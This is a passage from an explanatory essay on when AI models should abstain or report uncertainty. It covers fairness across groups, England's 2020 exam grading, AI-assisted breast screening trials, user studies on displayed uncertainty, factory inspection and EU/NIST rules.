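|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is a celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Is the bird a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
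| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lungs? | Tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | How are two sentences logically related? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

The least accurate group in CelebA was usually blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs. The gap between groups could widen even when accuracy rose for all of them. When the MultiNLI model answered only 50% of examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

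Jones and colleagues tested whether abstention favoured some groups by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. In the invented X-ray example, abstaining in this way would raise accuracy for patients with untreated fluid to about 65%, instead of lowering it to 40%. The real models also did substantially worse than this comparison on the worst-performing groups.

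The most effective remedy was to reduce the accuracy gap between groups before any abstention. Jones and colleagues trained new models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. These models had similar accuracy across groups when they answered everything, and abstaining consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. Small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires a group label for every training example, which developers often don't have.

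These experiments show that the harm can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose datasets on which earlier models had relied on misleading clues. The researchers also measured uncertainty using the model's confidence and a related measure based on random variation within the network, neither of which is a second-order calibrated report of misfit.

Such a report could reveal some errors that the model's confidence doesn't. Suppose a model relies entirely on the tube and gives every patient without one a 5% chance of fluid, which is the true average for that group. The model looks confident, but if any two doctors would agree about each scan, the true probability for each patient is 0 or 1. The epistemic variance is then 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22 percentage points. A hospital could send these scans to a radiologist, but the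 model would report the same variance for every patient without a tube, so the radiologist would have to read about 20 scans for each case of fluid.

Later work supports the warning about confidence. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* found that abstention reduced errors for Hispanic mortgage applicants but widened the gap between them and others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that predictive uncertainty is often highest for under-represented groups, and warns that abstention can then increase existing disparities. In its model of human decisions, a person doesn't see the prediction when uncertainty is high, so under-represented groups would more often depend on that person's unaided judgment.

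### Unequal abstention rates

Even if accuracy improves for everyone, a model can abstain more often on one group. In the X-ray example, it abstains on 50% of the patients with untreated fluid and 37% of the others. If a radiologist takes two days to read each remaining scan, the patients who need treatment are more likely to wait than the others.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines this gap in image classifiers built on pretrained vision-language models. It proves that coverage is equal for all groups at every threshold only if the score used for abstaining is statistically independent of group. Coverage can still be equal at one threshold by coincidence, and equal coverage does not guarantee equal accuracy. On Waterbirds, a margin-based score produced a larger coverage gap than another common score, the model's highest raw output, with all three pretrained models. On a second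 dataset, neither score was consistently better. Developers may therefore need to check the gap for the score, threshold and data they will use.

Some models abstain at fairly similar rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. At an overall abstention rate of about 20%, the rates for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. Abstention was higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8. The paper attributes this mostly to older students getting harder questions and does not treat it as unfair. Whether unequal abstention is unfair depends partly on what people get when the model abstains. The paper's view seems reasonable if students get another practice question, but less so if older students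 lose access to a useful service.

### England's 2020 school grades

In England, the fallback was so favourable that it gave an advantage to the students who received it. The government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use for admission. Teachers instead submitted the grade that each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, teachers gave an A or A* for 37.7% of A level entries. In 2019, 25.2% of entries received those grades.

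Ofqual wanted to keep national results close to those of earlier years, so it used a statistical model to adjust the grades. The model predicted how many students in each school would get each grade in a subject. It based this on the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking determined which student got which grade. This process lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%.

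Ofqual judged that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups, so it relied on the teachers' grades for them. This was a form of abstention, with class size as a rough substitute for measured misfit. The rule used the harmonic mean of the number of students that year and the number in the earlier years on which the prediction was based:

n = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students in 2020 + 0.5 ÷ students in earlier years)

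If n was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone determined the school's grades in that subject. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n)/10 and the model had the rest. A school with 8 students in 2020 and 24 in earlier years would have an n of 12, so the teachers' grades would count for 30%. If the teachers put 60% of the class at A or above and the model predicted 40%, the combined figure would be 46%. Schools with no earlier results in a subject kept their teachers' grades.

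Subjects with many small classes gained most. The last column below shows how far the share of A and A* grades exceeded Ofqual's national prediction:

| Subject | Schools using teachers' grades alone | Schools using the model alone | Excess of A and A* grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | 2.6% | 19.7 points |
| Music | 68.9% | 3.2% | 17.5 points |
| German | 69.7% | 2.1% | 15.8 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | 70.9% | 0.4 points |
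| Psychology | 8.3% | 71.2% | 0.5 points |

The effect also appears among students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a more advanced A level. In 2019, 73.3% of them got a higher grade in mathematics than in further mathematics. In 2020, only 57.4% did, and the share with equal grades rose from 26.5% to 39.5%. Because both grades belong to the same student, differences between the students who choose each subject can't easily explain the change. Ofqual attributes it to the larger proportion of small classes in further mathematics.

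Results also improved by different amounts in different types of school:

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 points |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 points |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 points |
| Sixth-form, further-education or tertiary college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 points |

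Small classes probably explain part of the independent schools' larger gain, but Ofqual did not break these results down by class size. It noted that changes also vary between types of school in a normal year. In 2019 they ranged from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8 across all types, including a small "other" category, a narrower spread than in 2020. The comparison also depends on the measure. Relative to their 2019 results, independent schools and comprehensives both increased their A and A* grades by about a tenth, while colleges gained hardly anything. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools.

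Ofqual had expected its rule to raise grades. Using 2019 data, it simulated teachers who graded 30% of students one grade too high. With the thresholds of 5 and 15, the national share of A and A* grades rose by 0.89 percentage points. Thresholds of 1 and 10 would have limited the rise to 0.43 points, but the model would have graded more classes for which it had little data.

It considered marking larger classes down to cancel out the rise, but rejected this because that would have put those students at an absolute disadvantage. It also could not tell which small classes had generous teachers. Lowering grades in all small classes by the average amount would have removed the advantage on average, but it would have penalised students whose teachers had been accurate.

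Ofqual found no evidence that its 2020 grading process had introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that adjustments to teachers' grades were similar across socio-economic groups, though they were larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. These comparisons do not rule out an advantage for small classes, because each socio-economic group includes students from classes of all sizes.

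According to the withdrawal notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), the decision to award teachers' grades instead of calculated ones was made on 17 August 2020. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that each student received the higher of the two grades. At least 37.7% of A level entries therefore received an A or A*. The model no longer put students in large classes at a disadvantage to those in small ones, but they could still lose out to students with more generous teachers.

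The decision not to use the model for small classes was statistically sound. It became unfair because the teachers' grades followed a more generous standard than the model's, and class size determined which standard applied to a student. A more accurate measure of how poorly the model fit would not have solved this, since students given teachers' grades would still have been graded more generously. Ofqual would have needed to bring teachers' standards into line beforehand, which it said it had no opportunity to do.

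### Setting abstention rates by group

Developers can control both how often a model abstains on each group and what it decides in the remaining cases. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) look for the classifier with the fewest errors that meets two conditions. For each group, the model must decide the share of cases the developer has chosen. Among those cases, it must give a favourable answer equally often in every group.

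The best classifier of this kind uses different thresholds for different groups. A developer can add these thresholds to an existing model and needs only unlabelled examples from each group to set them. With enough examples, the result nearly meets both conditions even if the original model is poor, although its accuracy still depends on that model. In experiments, moderate abstention let the classifier meet the fairness condition without the usual loss of accuracy. The developer can also choose to send more cases from a disadvantaged group to human experts.

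Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever handles the cases the model declines is accurate and fair, and they warn users not to overlook this assumption. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The model decides 800 cases in each group and approves 480 of them, so it meets both conditions exactly. A loan officer then approves 70% of the remaining applicants from the first group and 30% from the second. In total, 620 people from the first group and 540 from the second are approved.

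Equal abstention rates can also send the wrong people to the fallback. Suppose a model fits everyone in one group well but fits 40 of every 100 people in another badly. If it must abstain on 20% of each group, then for every 100 people in each, it will send 20 well-fitted people from the first group to the loan officer and still decide for 20 badly fitted people in the second. Abstaining on 0% of the first group and 40% of the second would be better if the officer is good at the job. The method allows different rates, but someone has to know how well the model fits each group. The method also requires each person's group at the time of the decision, and the law or missing records may make that unavailable.

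Learning to defer already takes the human's likely mistakes into account. Madras and colleagues (2018) added a fairness term to address the problem of an unfair fallback. Schreuder and Chzhen describe the term as penalising differences in error rates between groups. In the loan example, this could lead the model to decide more of the cases that the officer tends to wrongly refuse.

Madras and colleagues supported their claims with experiments. Schreuder and Chzhen object that the method has no theoretical guarantee and does not directly limit how many cases go to the human. Without such a limit, a company might find that the fairest system needs more loan officers than the company has.

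### Abstaining from unfair predictions

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) treats suspected discrimination as a separate reason to abstain. The system first looks for patterns of discrimination in the model's predictions. It then decides which of the affected predictions are unfair using situation testing, which compares a person with similar people from other groups.

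In a test on recidivism data from Wisconsin, the researchers relaxed the second step so that every prediction covered by a discriminatory pattern counted as unfair. This narrowed the differences between groups in error rates and favourable decisions more than the stricter version did. A human reviewer could still see the results of the comparison with similar people. This approach could catch some unfair, high-confidence decisions that a report of poor fit would miss. As with other methods, the outcome depends on the reviewer.

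Small groups are a problem for all these methods. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most fairness checks on abstention cover only broad groups, and that models that abstain when confidence is low do so disproportionately often for small subgroups. It proposes giving a small subgroup a prediction consistent with the larger groups it belongs to, so that fewer of its members go to the fallback. But if those members differ from the larger group in a way that the data are too sparse to reveal, the model will repeat the mistake of the lender that gave everyone with a short credit history the same 20% risk.

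When an employer uses a model to rank job candidates, the model abstains from comparisons between people rather than from separate decisions about each one. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that flags the pairs of candidates whose order is most uncertain. A person or another model with better information then compares them. The employer decides in advance what share of pairs it can review.

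The limit applies to all pairs together, so the reviews may fall mostly on one group. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and a 10% limit allows an employer to review 122 of them. If the model has little information about ten of the candidates, those ten appear in 445 pairs, and all 122 reviews could involve them. Review could help these candidates if the reviewer learns more about their work, but it could harm them if the reviewer is biased or if they lose the job because of the delay.

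An operator could also falsely claim that a model is uncertain to refuse service to certain people, and researchers including Rabanser and colleagues (2025) have proposed ways to audit for this. Even when the uncertainty is real, an audit of the model alone would miss the loan officer's bias and the generosity of England's teachers. An auditor therefore has to compare final decisions and waiting times across groups, including for the people on whom the model abstained.

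## The settings in which the report is worth most

The same report of poor fit can prevent serious harm in one setting and be almost useless in another. Six conditions account for most of the difference:

1. The model's fit varies between inputs. If it fits every case equally well or equally badly, the report is always the same and cannot show anyone which cases to check.
2. Errors are costly or hard to reverse. Every check has a price, so it has to prevent more harm than it costs.
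3. A better judge or cheap information is at hand. An expert who knows no more than the model adds expense without improving the decision.
4. There is time to use it. A report that arrives after the last moment for action has no effect.
5. The fallback can absorb many requests at once. Poor fit often has a shared cause, such as the power cut that sent hundreds of Waymo cars' questions to a small remote team.
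6. The person affected cannot spot the error. Someone who can see that an answer is wrong already has a warning.

If the third, fourth or fifth condition is not met, the report can lose nearly all of its value, because the fallback needs all three to work. The other three conditions mostly affect how large the benefit is.

### Breast-cancer screening

Breast cancer screening meets all six conditions fairly well. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks may grow for years before the next examination, while a false alarm leads to more tests and sometimes a biopsy. Women cannot check their own X-rays. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of images independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. Results can wait for days, and appointments spread the work fairly evenly.

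*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of screening software within the German programme. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 of these women.

The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. It tags the least suspicious examinations, about 57%, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has a "safety net" that activates only if a radiologist judges the examination to be clear. It then shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. For the rest, it displays no prediction, and radiologists read the images as they would without the software.

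This form of abstention has an unusually good fallback. The radiologists who take over would have read the images anyway, so even if the software abstained on every woman, the clinic would have no more work than before.

Radiologists using the software found more cancers:

| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
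| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted difference in recalls was small enough to be due to chance.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the software. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklists, and some preferred to use the software for tagged examinations and their usual viewer for the rest. The comparison group therefore had more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting examinations by the software's prediction and the team of radiologists who read them. Several alternative analyses gave similar results. The finding on recalls still depends heavily on the statistical model, because the correction reversed the difference between the groups.

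The safety net provides evidence that depends less on comparing the two groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses that, according to the researchers, radiologists would otherwise have missed. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients. More than half of the adjusted increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The study's follow-up was also too short to show whether fewer women developed cancer between screenings. Two of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

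### Did the software report fit or confidence?

The software reported its confidence as a score and abstained when the score fell between two thresholds. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had tested this method on past examinations in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. A middle score may mean that the images are ambiguous or that the model has learned too little about images of that kind, and the software treats both cases alike. A tumour with none of the signs the model has learned to detect could receive a very low score and be tagged "normal".

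The model's confidence still provided most of the benefit expected from a report of fit. In the earlier test, the model was less accurate than an average radiologist when it had to classify every case. On images from two clinics that had supplied no training data, it detected 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When it classified only the cases with very high or very low scores and left the rest to the radiologist, the share of cancers detected was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was one percentage point higher. Vara funded this test, which assumed that radiologists would accept all of the software's confident predictions.

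The PRAIM figures help explain why confidence was enough. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 examinations that the software tagged as normal, or 0.017%. This count leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed. If the average probability in a group is m, the epistemic variance cannot be greater than m × (1 − m), which here is about 0.00017. Radiologists found cancer in 1.4% of the remaining examinations, so the variance there could be about 80 times as large. When predictions are calibrated and very close to 0, the average misfit must be small, so reporting it separately adds little.

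A report of fit could be more useful for the examinations in the middle. Some may be hard for the model but easy for a radiologist, while others may be unclear to everyone until the woman has an ultrasound scan. Screening programmes that use double reading already have the data to train such a model, because two radiologists independently judge the same images. A variance learned from their disagreements could still fail to reveal a mistake that most radiologists make.

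Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave the model a separate uncertainty output. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that they used 41,469 past examinations, half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. The model decided alone on the 38% of examinations where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This combination found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and ordinary double reading found 6.7, with almost equal recall rates.

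The model's uncertainty output identified where it was less reliable. Given one examination with cancer and one without, the model ranked the one with cancer higher 96% of the time when it was certain and 87% when it was not. It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Their examinations would still go to two radiologists, so in this case the group with more abstentions would keep the standard service.

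But the researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of an average score. For a binary outcome, that entropy depends only on the average, so it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty either.

A model can report plausible confidence even when it cannot read its input. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an experimental classifier built to judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but not yet used with patients. When installed without the component that converts text into tokens, it started without an error and gave well-formed probabilities that reflected only how common each level of urgency was.

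### A randomised trial of triage

The Swedish trial MASAI assigned women to two groups at random, which avoids the problem of radiologists choosing when to use the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results for about 106,000 women. In one group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

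The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists also had 44.2% less reading to do.

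*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the MASAI trial triaged examinations by risk, sending those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. A risk score doesn't measure how well the model fits an examination, and a low score can be badly wrong, so the second radiologist did not necessarily see the examinations that the model fitted worst. The trial also introduced triage and marking together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The trial is good evidence that a model's score can direct experts' attention safely, but it did not test whether a report of the model's fit can do the same.

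Clinics also have to check that the thresholds suit their own patients and machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software at 12 sites in England's health service. The software had done well on past examinations, but on 9,266 live cases the inputs had changed enough that the thresholds needed adjusting. The software did not influence care during the trial, so the unadjusted thresholds put no patients at risk.

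### How people use reported uncertainty

In PRAIM, the software controlled when radiologists saw a tag or an alert, and otherwise they worked as normal, so they did not have to interpret an uncertainty score. In many other systems, a person has to decide how to respond to a number or a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and the evidence that people do this well is weak.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on the words the model was least certain about.

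None of the three displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model. People who saw scores for each step also checked the internet less, perhaps because the display itself felt like a check. Villavicencio and colleagues used realistic scores, which were often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more. They also suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to make much difference.

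*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. The effect was statistically clear, with a partial eta squared of 0.12, meaning that the AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation left after allowing for other factors. It was small in absolute terms. Among people who got no explanation, average confidence was 5.88 on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain and 5.68 when it was not. Explaining why the AI was uncertain did not change people's overall confidence.

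Doctors responded more strongly in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a study of software that outlines signs of the disease on scans. Nine physicians made 270 evaluations, some with the software's uncertainty displayed and some without. Seeing the uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, a large effect (Cohen's d of 0.80), and shortened the average review from 45 seconds to 39. They may have learned where to look, or the display may have made them less careful. Trust ratings and review times can't show which, because neither measures whether the doctors caught more of the software's mistakes.

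Confident advice can also discourage people from admitting their own ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people answered questions with or without automatically displayed AI advice. Those shown the advice said "I don't know" less often, by about 33 percentage points. Their accuracy was lower by 20 points when little was at stake and by about 13 when the stakes were higher. The size of that loss depends on how often the advice was wrong, so a more accurate system would not cause the same loss. But a person who would have asked someone else may not do so after reading a confident answer.

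If the system declines to advise instead, the effect depends on who is using it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal-finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others had an AI that sometimes withheld it. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who didn't tended to accept less.

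The experiment withheld advice at random, and the advice was always sound, so differences in its quality cannot explain the result. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it mainly to mental effort, because confident users find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. Experts who received advice every time became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on, and the decline was smaller when the AI sometimes abstained. Abstention is a poor fallback for novices unless someone else can help, because it leaves them to make an unfamiliar decision alone.

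Even someone who reads the report correctly needs knowledge the model lacks to make better decisions with it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people rely more on the AI's confident answers but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Radiologists meet the condition of being a better judge more often than members of the public answering hard medical questions.

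Statistical guarantees are also easy to misread. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers describe prediction sets as "personalised", although the guarantee is an average over many cases. If a 90% guarantee holds 95% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 70% of the time for the rest, the average is still 90%, but a doctor treating someone in the second group would be badly misled.

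Many clinicians would nevertheless welcome a system that reports its limits. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI that prescribes medicine, distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty without being told their names. When the uncertainty was aleatoric, 15.3% preferred the AI to abstain and 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. When it was epistemic, 46.9% preferred abstention. These are preferences in imagined cases, so they do not show that clinicians would decide better.

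Chatrath and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their patient-record audits. An agent can return "indeterminate" either because data are missing or because the case is medically ambiguous. A clinician can look for missing data, but no record will settle a medical ambiguity.

Together, these results favour systems in which the report triggers a definite action, such as sending a case to a second radiologist, so that nobody has to interpret a percentage. Where users do have to interpret one, developers should test whether the users' final decisions improve, because measuring changes in trust or agreement is a poor substitute.

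### Factory inspection

Factories can often use a report of poor fit without anyone having to interpret it. A machine can move a doubtful part to a separate tray, where a worker measures it again. The part can usually wait, and whoever buys or uses it may be unable to spot a defect.

*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) trains a model to abstain by adding a "reserve" to its usual list of possible answers. In training, the model divides a stake of 1 among the possible answers and the reserve, as if placing bets. It gets back k times whatever it staked on the right answer, plus the whole reserve, and its score is the logarithm of the total. The model abstains when the reserve is larger than its biggest stake on any answer.

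Suppose a part is either sound or defective and k is 1.5. If the likelier answer has a 90% probability, the best strategy is to stake 0.7 on it and reserve 0.3, so the model answers. If the probability is 70%, the best strategy is to stake 0.1 and reserve 0.9, so the model abstains. The model switches from abstaining to answering at a probability of about 83%.

The best stakes depend only on the probabilities, so the method behaves like Chow's rule and reacts to total uncertainty, although Butt and colleagues present it as a way to handle epistemic uncertainty. Even with no epistemic uncertainty about the estimate that 70% of a certain type of part are sound, the model would abstain on all of them. The illustration in Butt and colleagues' paper is consistent with this, since the rejected cases lie mostly near the boundaries between classes.

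On 266,170 reports about medical devices from a US government database, a model that abstained on 10% of cases had a 48% lower error rate on the rest. This implies that the 10% contained about 53% of all the errors, so an inspector who checked them would find mistakes roughly five times as often as one who checked a random tenth. When the model abstained on about 30%, its accuracy on the remaining reports was nearly perfect.

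These reports concern devices that had already left the factory. In the study's synthetic manufacturing data, abstaining on 9% of decisions reduced errors by up to 63%. The researchers did not test what happened when a person took over those decisions, so the results show that the model can identify its own likely mistakes but not that factories would ship fewer defective devices.

Whether a factory also needs to know the cause of the uncertainty depends on what the part is worth. If a plastic cap costs 2 to make and 5 to inspect, the factory should throw away every cap it is too unsure of to ship, whatever the reason for the doubt. But a factory making metal implants that cost 400 each, with a detailed scan costing 20, benefits from knowing which doubtful implants a scan would resolve. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why a report of fit may add nothing to a confidence score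 on one production line and save a lot of money on another.

### Five settings compared

The table compares five settings, including screening and factory inspection, ordered from most favourable on the left to least favourable on the right. Its entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Condition | Breast screening | Factory inspection | Lending | Driverless taxis | Everyday chatbot answers |
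|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit varies between inputs | Yes, for example with breast density | Yes, especially after changes in materials or design | Yes, worst for short credit histories | Yes, worst in unusual conditions | Yes, widely between subjects |
| Errors are costly or hard to reverse | Yes | From trivial to fatal | Yes for applicants, less so for lenders | Yes, sometimes fatal | Usually not |
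| Better judge or cheap information | Radiologists and further scans | Second measurement | Bank statements, rent records | Remote workers, who may see no more than the car | Web search, if the user does it |
| Time to use it | Days | Minutes to days | Days | Seconds while moving | Usually plenty |
| Fallback can absorb many requests | Yes, if two radiologists already read everything | Yes, if the line can stop | Partly, at a cost | Poorly in a city-wide emergency | Yes, since users do their own checking |
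| Person affected cannot spot the error | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually, until too late | Sometimes |

Screening comes first because it has no serious weakness, though its advantage depends on keeping enough radiologists. If a health service used the software to justify halving their number, those who remained might be unable to read all the examinations left to them when a new type of scanner made the model abstain on most.

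Factory inspection ranks below screening because many defects are harmless and cost little, though it would rank equally high for implants and brake parts. It has an advantage over a taxi fleet when many cases go wrong at once. If a new supplier's steel makes the model uncertain about every part, the manager can stop the line, and the delay won't damage the parts.

In lending, the main weakness is incentives, because the lender pays for the checks but part of the benefit goes to applicants it would otherwise refuse. Lenders will also find it harder to verify a report of misfit than screening programmes will, since each loan has only one outcome.

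Driverless taxis make some of the most dangerous errors, but they rank fourth because remote staff can be too slow or too busy to help. A company could reasonably rank them above lending if its cars slowed down automatically as soon as the model reported uncertainty and had somewhere safe to stop.

Most errors in everyday chatbot answers do little harm. A user who asks for a film recommendation or a better opening for an email can judge the result without knowing how well the model fits the task. A factual mistake is harder to see, and people tend to accept it if it sounds confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of answers that contained expressions of certainty. From this and how often each model was confidently wrong, it estimated that users would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o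 and 40% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be wrong less often, but people's tendency to rely on confident answers matters for any model that sounds certain.

The low rank applies to the average chatbot question. Someone who asks about a drug dose risks a serious error, probably can't recognise it, and can get a better answer from a pharmacist in a few minutes. That request is more like screening than like asking for a film recommendation. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by concentrating on questions about health, law and money, where abstaining is more likely to be worth the inconvenience.

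### What the rules ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close to asking for a report on each decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out NIST's "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. For instance, a system for identifying birds should report that it cannot identify a bird if it is given a picture of an apple or a photograph too blurred to classify. The principle is voluntary and does not require a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

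Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act are binding, but they mostly concern the system as a whole. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires information that helps users interpret the output, and instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

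None of these articles explicitly requires every decision to come with a measure of uncertainty or fit. A company might provide one to meet Article 14, since overseers can hardly know when to override a system if its decisions all appear equally certain. It could instead argue that training and general warnings are enough.

An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so the three articles do not apply directly to driverless taxis. Ordinary chatbots are generally outside the high-risk class. Even after December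 2027, a lender could probably comply by publishing accuracy figures for its model and training its loan officers, without telling them which applicants the model fits badly.
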